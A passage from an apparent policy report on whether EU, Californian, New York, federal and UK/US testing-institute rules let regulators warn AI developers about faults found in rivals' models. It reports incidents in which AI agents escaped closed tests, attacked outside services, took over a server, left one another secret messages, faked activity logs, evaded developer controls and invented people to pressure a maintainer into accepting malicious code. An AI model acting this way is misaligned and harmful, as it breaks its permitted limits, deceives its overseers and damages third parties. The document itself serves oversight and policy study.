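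*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) criticized the draft for assuming that each incident has one cause in one system. Its main concern was systems that interact, such as pricing programs that push up each other's prices. But the assumption would also hinder warnings, because a supplier that has to explain only its own system has little reason to mention that a competitor's system failed in the same way. The paper also objected that the draft gave users, researchers and other outsiders no structured way to report.

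The Omnibus changed who receives some incident reports. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) generally puts the AI Office in charge of supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For those systems, the Office has the same role as a national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If OpenAI built a high-risk system on its own model, a report about that system would presumably go to the Office.

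### What confidentiality allows

Article 78 of the Act (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) is the main obstacle to a warning. It requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn in doing so, and to protect trade secrets, inspections and investigations, public security and criminal proceedings, among other things.

The Office would almost certainly break this rule by forwarding a developer's report to competitors, unless the developer had agreed or had already published the contents. The report might describe an unreleased model, a private test environment and how the company monitors its agents. An anonymised notice could leave all of this out. For example, the Office could ask developers to search their test records for agents that reached the internet without permission. This request would reveal no trade secret, and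 Anthropic found its breaches through such a search.

Removing the reporting company's name would give it fairly little anonymity, because only a few companies train the most capable models. Competitors might guess which one had reported, especially if the notice followed a news story. The Office would also have to leave out details that only one company's test could have produced, and some of those details may be the ones recipients need most.

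The best argument for a franker warning is Article 78(4), under which the confidentiality rules do not affect the rights or obligations of the Commission and national authorities concerning "the exchange of information and the dissemination of warnings". On a broad reading, legislators expected authorities to issue warnings and did not want confidentiality to stop them. On that reading, the Office could name the developer and describe the fault in as much detail as recipients needed.

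On a narrower reading, the paragraph only preserves rights that other rules already grant. This fits the wording better, since a rule that leaves rights unaffected doesn't create new ones. The paragraph would still have an effect. For instance, the Omnibus lets the Office use powers from a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks, including the power to order a company to alert users at risk. The Office could order a chatbot's maker to warn its users, and the maker could not object that the danger was confidential. But like an airworthiness directive, that warning would go to the product's users and not to rival manufacturers.

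No article of the Act expressly allows the Office to tell one developer about a fault in another's model. The Office doesn't need express permission to send an anonymised notice, because such a notice binds nobody and reveals nothing protected. A notice with a name and confidential details would depend on the broad reading, and would also have to comply with the EU treaties, which separately bind officials to professional secrecy about companies. A careful lawyer would tell the Office to ask for the reporting developer's consent before sending one.

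The second paragraph of Article 78 requires authorities to delete the data they collect as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. If the Office treats the purpose of a report as checking one developer's compliance, it may have to delete the data when it closes the case, even though an old report can matter later, as the Byron case showed. The Office could avoid this by deciding from the start that it also collects reports to compare them across developers.

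None of this obliges the Office to write to anyone. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the EU regime does not require independent investigations of incidents or routine sharing of lessons by developers across the industry. So if the Office says nothing, the developer that reported the incident does not have to warn its competitors.

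### Powers that could carry a warning

The table shows how each of the main provisions affects a notice to other developers.

| Provision | Notice naming the developer | Anonymised notice |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55(1)(c): reports to the Office and national authorities | Not required | Not required |
| Article 78(1): confidentiality | Barred if it reveals protected details | Permitted if it reveals none |
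| Article 78(3): consultation before disclosing some information on police, border and asylum systems | Consultation first, where it applies | Consultation first, where it applies |
| Article 78(4): existing rights to exchange information and issue warnings | Permitted only if another rule grants the right, on the narrow reading | Permitted, but hardly needed |
| Article 78(5): exchange with foreign regulators | Permitted to regulators, not to developers | Permitted to regulators, not to developers |
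| Article 90: alerts from the scientific panel | Not required; the alert goes to the Office | Not required; the alert goes to the Office |
| Article 91: requests for information | Barred if it reveals protected details | Permitted as part of a question |
| Articles 92 and 93: evaluations and corrective measures | Not required | Not required |

The rule on foreign regulators allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign authorities that have a confidentiality agreement with the EU. Sharing this information could help a US or British authority recognize a fault it had also seen. But the Office does not need to go through the US government to warn an American developer, since it can write to any company that sells a model in the EU.

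The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the Office. Under Article 90, it can send the Office an alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the Office may then investigate. The panel could help with the generic determination because its members can judge whether a weakness in one model is likely to exist in others. The panel has no duty to tell developers what it concludes.

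The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. These measures concern the developer's own model, so it would be awkward to use them to order the developer to brief its competitors. But the developer could offer to brief them. Under Article 93 the Commission can make a developer's commitments binding if they would reduce a systemic risk, and a promise to tell others about a shared fault might qualify.

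Requests for information are the most promising of these powers. Under Article 91 the Commission can require a developer to supply the information needed to show that it complies with the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

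After one developer's report, the Office could send something close to an NRC bulletin, asking every developer of a highly capable model whether its agents had ever reached the internet from a closed test, how it had checked, and what would stop them now. Recipients would learn of the fault from the request and would have to answer by a set date. The Office would learn how widespread the fault was without revealing who had reported it. It could ask only about matters that bear on the recipient's own compliance, but most serious faults would qualify because developers must assess and reduce systemic risks.

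The Code gives even an ordinary letter from the Office some force. Signatories must identify the risks their models pose, and their sources include incident reports and guidance from the Office and the scientific panel. A signatory that received a notice would be expected to consider it in its next risk assessment, and must report that assessment to the Office. Recipients of the NRC's information notices don't have to file such a report.

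### The Signatory Taskforce

The Office also meets the companies that have signed the Code in a group called the Signatory Taskforce, where they discuss how to apply the Code. If the Office gave a warning there instead of by letter, engineers could ask questions, and the Office could describe an unfixed weakness without telling attackers about it.

A closed meeting would not solve the confidentiality problem, though, because it would include the competitors from whom a company most wants to keep its secrets. The Office could instead ask the developer that reported the failure to present it. A company is free to disclose its own secrets, and its engineers would explain the failure better than officials could. Whether a company agreed would depend on how embarrassing the failure was and whether it expected its rivals to be as open about their own failures.

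The Taskforce's membership is a bigger limitation. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, and a year later it was one of the four developers whose agents had broken into outside systems during tests. If the Office had relied on the Taskforce to pass on a warning that summer, the warning could have missed Meta. The signatories also include smaller firms that don't train the most capable models and have no use for the details of a dangerous technique. The Office would do better to write first to every developer that might have the fault, whether or not it had signed, and then use the Taskforce for discussion.

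### OpenAI's notification about Hugging Face

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's public announcement, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent a notification. EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* quotes him praising the cooperation, but he declined to give details. Commission officials later described OpenAI's and Anthropic's briefings as voluntary. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report.

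The argument that OpenAI had no duty to report relies mainly on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and one of the two models involved was unreleased. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. The harm is also hard to match to the Act's definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure is known to have failed, and it isn't obvious that stolen login credentials amount to serious harm to property.

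There are good replies to both points. DIGITAL SME, the trade association for small technology firms, notes in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. MLex (2026) also reports that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes a closed test and affects real systems. As for the harm, the Code sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, so its drafters evidently thought such a breach could be a serious incident.

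Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right. The case for a duty to report is fairly strong because a released model took part. If only the unreleased model had escaped, OpenAI could have relied on the exemption much more confidently, although the danger to Hugging Face would have been the same. Developers do their riskiest tests on their newest models, so the Office could easily miss the failures that other developers most need to hear about.

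OpenAI's later conduct shows how much discretion the rules leave. Between May 11 and July 2, its agents used DseWiki, a German website for programmers, as a message board. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to get around their restrictions, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web*. On September 7, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report about this, but he wouldn't say when.

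Hennis doubts that OpenAI had to file that report, because an obscure wiki full of agents' notes is hard to fit into the Act's definition. OpenAI apparently filed it anyway. But it sent no formal report about RubyGems, the software service its agents targeted in May, a Commission spokesman told Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. OpenAI said that its agents had used the service for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. (Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Regnier's statement to the contrary is more direct evidence.)

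The Office learned about RubyGems after outside researchers had published their findings, so it could not have warned anyone first. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it to its own agents, so even with the Hugging Face notification, the Office could have warned competitors only hours before the news reached them. The wiki offered a better opportunity. If OpenAI had reported it in June, the Office could have asked other developers to check public websites for messages from their own agents while the wiki was still in use.

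The Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, and the Commission announced that it was adding 38 staff to the Office. Later that month, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to August 24, while Mondaq gives August 29. The Office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The developers of the most advanced models also had to answer questions about safety and security.

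Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, described those questions in October. They covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests went to leading developers around the world.

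About a month after hearing of the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic, the Office therefore demanded that competing developers answer questions about the weakness the breaches had exposed. No other public body is known to have come closer to passing on a warning after these breaches. But the Office is not known to have told the recipients what had gone wrong at the two companies or what to look for in their own records. By late August, the recipients could have read much of this in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own posts.

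It is also unclear whether the recipients had to answer. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the Office, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes requests about models as binding, so the recipients may have had to answer despite the title.

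By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches they had reported, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin, who had not independently verified the Euronews report, adds that both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

An investigation may establish an incident's causes better than the company's own report would, which could eventually lead to a more useful warning. In the meantime, Article 78 gives the Office a reason to keep its findings confidential. The two companies that briefed the Commission before going public are now under investigation, and seeing this may make other developers less willing to volunteer information that the law doesn't clearly require. The scope of the testing exemption is also in dispute. If it covers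 internal tests even when a model escapes, a developer could argue that the Office has no right to ask what its unreleased models did in those tests.

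## What US states may do with an incident report

In August 2026, a California official told state lawmakers that OpenAI had not been required to report the attack on Hugging Face. If the state had received a report, its law would have let officials send it to other parts of government, but the law does not list AI developers as recipients. New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same way, so if California's law doesn't require a company to report a failure, theirs probably won't either.

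California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

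### A report of four items

Section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, asks for only four things in a report to Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- "a short and plain statement" describing it
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of the model

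A developer could cover all of this in a paragraph without explaining what caused the failure or how to prevent it. A nuclear plant's event report has to be far more detailed. Cal OES would often have too little information to judge whether other developers' models had the same fault. The developer may amend its report if it learns more but doesn't have to, and nothing in the section lets Cal OES demand answers to further questions.

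The developer must file within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be a police force, so Cal OES may not be the first to hear about the most urgent cases.

Had the Hugging Face attack qualified, OpenAI could have waited until August 4 to report it, two weeks after announcing it publicly.

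Members of the public can report incidents too, so Hugging Face could have filed its own report. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### Who may see a report

The table shows who may receive different kinds of information from Cal OES. The last two rows come from a separate law on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which Cal OES leads.

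| Information | Permitted recipients |
|---|---|
| Critical safety incident reports | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| Annual report, anonymized and aggregated | Legislature and Governor |
| Summaries of risks from internal use of models | Staff with a specific need to know |
| The Center's warnings of cyberattacks | Government agencies and "nongovernmental partners" |
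| Cyber threat information shared under the Center's planned AI playbook | Approved state employees and state contractors |

The law allows but doesn't require Cal OES and the state attorney general to pass on incident reports. Before sending a report to anyone, each must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

The reports are also exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a rival developer can't get one through a public records request. CalMatters reported in December 2025 that even the copies lawmakers receive may have passages removed to protect trade secrets.

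An exemption of this kind normally lets an agency withhold a record but does not forbid releasing it. The list of recipients is the bigger obstacle. Legislators named four kinds of recipient, all in government, so a court would probably conclude that they did not mean Cal OES to send reports to competing companies.

But the list covers "reports", and a warning doesn't have to include one. Like the EU's AI Office, Cal OES could probably send developers an anonymized notice, though it has no duty to. The section doesn't expressly permit or forbid this. A cautious lawyer might object that legislators provided for anonymized information in the annual report and meant Cal OES to use that report rather than separate notices.

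Cal OES could also send the full report to a federal agency, which could then warn developers. The section doesn't limit what the federal government may do with the report.

### The annual report

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August 2026.

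Other developers are unlikely to learn much from what Cal OES publishes. If only one incident qualifies in a year, Cal OES has nothing to aggregate. It could write that one model had deceived its developer, and engineers elsewhere would learn that this can happen but not what to test for. If it described how the model got past the monitoring, they could try the same method on their own models. But readers might then work out which company had reported, and the law bars details that would compromise that company's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

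Cal OES's own report could also come very late, because the office might receive a firm's incident report in January 2027 and not have to include it until January 2028.

An empty report could mean that no serious failures had occurred, that none met the legal definition, or that companies weren't reporting. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

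Cal OES also has to decide which reports matter. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists how to sort incident information among the choices California still has to make. One of Ziosi's twelve co-authors has since joined Cal OES, which suggests that the agency is hiring people who know the subject.

### The Cybersecurity Integration Center

Developers file their reports through Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which is headed "California Cybersecurity Integration Center". The Center has a much wider duty to share information than SB 53 gives Cal OES. Under the Center's statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, it "shall provide warnings of cyberattacks to government agencies and nongovernmental partners" and must help private companies protect vulnerable networks. Its members include the state police, the FBI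 and the US Department of Homeland Security.

This probably doesn't extend to the reports themselves, though it looks like a way around SB 53's list. When a specific rule conflicts with a general one, courts usually apply the specific rule, and SB 53 has a specific rule for these reports. The Center's law also requires it to preserve business confidentiality when it shares information.

The Center could still warn companies about an attack it learned of from a report, provided it left out the confidential parts. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, it could have told AI companies that agents were using exposed login credentials to break into outside systems, without forwarding OpenAI's account or saying who ran the agents. That would have been a warning about a cyberattack in the ordinary sense. The Center would have weaker grounds for warning about a model that deceived its developer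 without attacking anyone, or one that helped a user with a biological weapon.

By January 1, 2027, the Center must also write a "California AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook" to help cybersecurity and AI specialists share information. The playbook will mostly bring information into the state government. Companies that sell AI services to the state will have to report threats and vulnerabilities in those services, and the Center may invite others to do so voluntarily.

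Sharing in the other direction is tightly restricted. Information about cyber threats and defenses received under the playbook is confidential "notwithstanding any other law", and may go only to state employees and contractors approved as needing it. Another developer could therefore receive it only if it had a state contract and was approved. A company that wanted the Center to warn others might do better to contact it outside the playbook.

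### Whether the Hugging Face attack qualified

These routes matter only if the developer has something to report. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, compared the attack with the law's four categories of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and the attack didn't cause enough to qualify.

| Category | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, causing death or injury | Not met: no one was hurt |
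| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Not met |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | Control was lost, but no one was hurt |
| Deception by a model to get past its developer's controls or monitoring | Disputed |

The deception category also requires that the model act outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

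OpenAI's evaluation measured how well agents could attack computers in a closed environment. It wasn't meant to test whether they would deceive OpenAI or break into a real company, so this exception probably doesn't apply.

In July, Arnold and Llerena found the evidence of deception uncertain because public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR later reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception considerably stronger.

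The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible damage, and that this attack did little damage compared with the disasters the law describes. But hundreds of agents attacked an outside company together while evading their developer's controls. If that doesn't show increased risk, it is hard to think of an event with so little damage that would. A developer has to make this judgment itself before it reports, often without the facts that an investigation would uncover.

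Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". METR's report came out more than two weeks later, so he could not have considered it. But a Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't address the evidence of deception.

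California legislators chose this narrow scope. A September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Under this scope, if a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless someone was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice gives a developer five days to report such a theft.

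### Proposals to widen the law

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by having developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, an earlier and broader safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

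The word "could" in OpenAI's proposal would bring in near misses, and the proposal would also cover unreleased models. But it is limited to threats against third parties, so it might not have covered the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's own servers, discovered on July 5. Neither Engadget nor *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes a change that would have the state warn other developers.

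In September, Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to agents working "at times independently and at times collectively" to defeat security measures. The recommendations, published in November, would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under a 48-hour deadline, OpenAI could still have reported the Hugging Face attack a day after announcing it. The shorter deadline would matter more for failures that companies don't announce.

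The recommendations would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. After each order, Cal OES would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which is based on a report by the Anadolu news agency. This comes closest to relaying one firm's incident to the whole industry, because the guidance could go to every developer. But the process would follow only a danger grave enough for a shutdown order, so most near misses would not lead to any guidance.

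Licensed outside testers would also have to give the state their unredacted findings. If one tester worked for several developers, as Irregular did, the state might notice a shared fault from those findings before any developer reported it. Officials would still need permission to tell the other developers.

The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). When he signed SB 53, the Governor of California (2025) also announced that the state's Department of Technology would recommend updates to the law every year.

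Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. The lawsuit may eventually make useful details public. But his office is also one of the two that can pass on incident reports, so companies may be more guarded in writing them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York could therefore learn of a qualifying incident well before it must be reported to California.

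The choice of department is promising because it already passes on warnings in another industry. It regulates banks and insurers, which must tell it about serious cyberattacks. In February 2021, after auto insurers reported that thieves were taking driver's license numbers from insurance-quote websites, it warned other companies, including the insurers' competitors. But the department licenses insurers and can require them to improve their security, whereas AI developers don't need its license to operate.

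Illinois passed its own law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena find that all three states define a critical safety incident the same way and ask for little more than a date and a brief summary. A shorter deadline in one state would not help with an event like the Hugging Face attack, because the same doubts about deception and catastrophic risk would arise there.

Arnold and Llerena also object that some state laws restrict what officials may do with companies' assessments of the risks from using their own models internally. They think such information will be much less useful "if locked away in a state agency in Illinois". The assessments may describe worrying behavior that never became a reportable incident, and other developers could learn from it. The federal government, which is better placed than a single state to deal with threats to national security, might also need the information.

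All three laws focus on companies that train frontier models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's new rules, argues that independent incident reporting should also cover open models and the agents built on them. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. If someone released such a worm, there might be no frontier developer required to report it. California encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models, but doesn't require them to.

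### The federal position

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, as Mission Local noted in September 2026. Members of Congress have demanded that OpenAI hand over records about the attack, with little success.

However, Congress has already passed a law that requires a federal agency to share warnings drawn from companies' reports of cyberattacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to make rules requiring certain companies to report major incidents within 72 hours. If a report concerns an ongoing threat or a security flaw, CISA must immediately review it for technical details that it can anonymize and send to others who may need them, along with ways to defend against the threat.

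That clause supplies most of what California's law lacks. It requires the agency to look for lessons in a report and pass them on quickly, and it protects the company that reported. But only companies that suffer an attack must report, so OpenAI would not have had to report what its agents did to Hugging Face. The clause also wouldn't cover a model that deceived its developer without causing a cyber incident.

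Bills aimed at AI have taken other approaches. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a 2024 House bill that expired with that Congress, would have had NIST add AI flaws to its National Vulnerability Database and consider a voluntary system for tracking incidents. It would have made more information public, but developers would still have had to find what applied to them. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would require developers to put their most advanced models through a federal testing program before release. The tests would mainly look for dangers in each model, but testing several companies' models could also reveal shared failures without any incident report.

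A federal reporting system could also replace California's. Section 22757.13 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of reporting to California, if the federal reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. Those standards don't have to include sharing reports with California. Cal OES could therefore approve a federal system that has no duty to warn other developers, and then stop receiving the reports it would need to issue its own warning.

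## Whether government testing institutes pass one developer's flaws to others

The British and American testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, test models from several competing developers, often before release, so they can find flaws without waiting for incident reports. When they find a flaw, they tell the model's developer. Neither is publicly known to have privately warned a competitor about such a flaw. But in 2026 AISI published an account of misconduct by models from two developers, and it tested a later model for the same behavior before that model's release.

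### Access by agreement

Both institutes can test unreleased models only because developers let them. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave it access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

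In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated its older ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and experts from other government agencies can take part in the evaluations.

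AISI also relies on voluntary agreements. It announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, the same day CAISI announced its own.

Developers have shared a great deal with the institutes. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. Anthropic gave both institutes details of how its safeguards work, along with a record of known vulnerabilities.

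The terms on secrecy are much less clear. NIST wrote that CAISI's agreements "support information-sharing" and allow testing in classified environments, but neither its announcement nor OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of the work specify who may share what with whom. An outsider can't tell from them whether an institute needs a developer's permission to publish a finding or tell a rival about it.

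### From discovery to publication

OpenAI and Anthropic both described their work with the institutes on September 12, 2025. That July, CAISI's testers had attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. They found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then devised an attack that exploited them and succeeded about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers reported the flaws immediately and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

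AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse took longer, from May to August 2025. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI handled more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, an attacker would have needed sophisticated techniques and would have set off many warnings while developing them.

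An institute can check a repair unusually well by trying the attack again, for as long as the developer keeps giving it access. Unlike the NRC, it doesn't need an inspector on site.

Both institutes also tested the filters Anthropic uses to block attempts to get around its safety rules. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one attack led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. A rival with similar filters might well have had the same weakness. The testers tailored other attacks to Anthropic's defenses, and a warning about those would probably have been less useful to other developers.

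The companies disclosed these findings themselves, in general terms and after making repairs. A competitor could learn what kinds of attack had worked, but not enough to repeat them. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mostly refers readers to the two companies' posts. In it, AISI says the work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and to help leading developers improve their security. Anthropic encouraged other companies to work with the institutes and "share their own lessons more widely".

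If a developer fixes a flaw that a testing institute found and nobody publishes the finding, outsiders won't know the flaw existed, so they can't count such cases.

### Six ways to reach a competitor

In late October 2026, AISI's public list of its blog posts went back to February 2024. None of the titles mentions a warning to a second developer, but a private warning would probably not appear there. The list does include examples of most other ways a finding could spread.

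| Route | Documented case | What a second developer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The same test on its own model | AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for behavior it had seen mostly in Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Whether its model has the fault |
| Shared test software | AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, in 2024 and more of its software in 2026 | How to run a test |
| Research | AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that poisoning training data may be easier than people had believed | What kind of attack to prepare for |
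| Trend report | AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* | That a weakness is common |
| Exchange between institutes | AISI and CAISI jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in 2024 | Nothing, unless an institute tells it |
| Direct warning | None known | What to look for, possibly before publication |

Software, research and trend reports have the usual limits of publication. A developer can't use the trend report's finding about universal jailbreaks, for example, to learn which techniques work on its own model.

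The institutes routinely run the same tests on competing models. AISI publishes named models' scores on a set of 95 short hacking tasks. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. These scores measure ability, but an institute can compare models' flaws in the same way.

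Findings probably also spread through the testers. In 2025 AISI tested safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI during the same months. A tester who had just got past one company's filters would naturally try something similar on the other's, without having to mention where the idea came from. The UK government says that AISI's findings feed into "day-to-day engagement with AI companies", which could also include informal hints.

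Government testing institutes have mostly talked to each other about how to test models. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together and to share research and access to models. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A wider network has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It met in Seoul that month and had just completed its first shared guidance on best practice, according to AISI (2026). If the British institute told the American one about a flaw, the American institute could look for it in models from xAI, for example, but neither institute is known to have passed on information about a flaw in this way.

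A developer that builds a remedy with a government can also share it with other developers. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. The company planned to describe its approach to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with the agency.

### The 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI was comparing seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent has to break into computers and retrieve a piece of data. It had turned off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access so they could download tools. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within about an hour.

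AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers all 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, so this was a near miss.

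The figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other models did nothing similar in the remaining 44. These are not reliable failure rates, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. That agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the task instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds.

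The misconduct also spread from one company's model to another's. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another lab's agent, presumably Mythos 5, had left in public view. Neither developer could have discovered this by testing only its own models.

AISI told OpenAI on August 3, six days after finding the problem, that models from OpenAI and another lab had acted outside their permitted limits. OpenAI therefore heard privately about a failure in a competitor's model, but only because its own model was also involved. OpenAI published its own account on August 4 without naming the other lab. AISI also notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with it to inform the users the agent had contacted.

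AISI wrote that it was disclosing the incident "so others can learn from our experience". It told other evaluators to restrict internet access, monitor tests as they run, and assume that a capable agent may exceed its instructions. It also paused its own riskiest hacking tests. When it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, it described its repairs in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

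AISI's disclosure was commendably open and came faster than the NRC's notice about Byron. But AISI had run the test and made some of the mistakes, so it was partly reporting on itself. The case is therefore weaker evidence that AISI would publicly name a developer whose model had failed in an ordinary test.

### From Mythos 5 to GPT-6 Astra

AISI next checked whether a new model would do the same thing. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, AISI put it through simulated hacking tests, again with the filters off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites AISI's own incident and those at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as the reason for the tests. This time language models simulated everything outside the agent, so the agent could not reach a real target.

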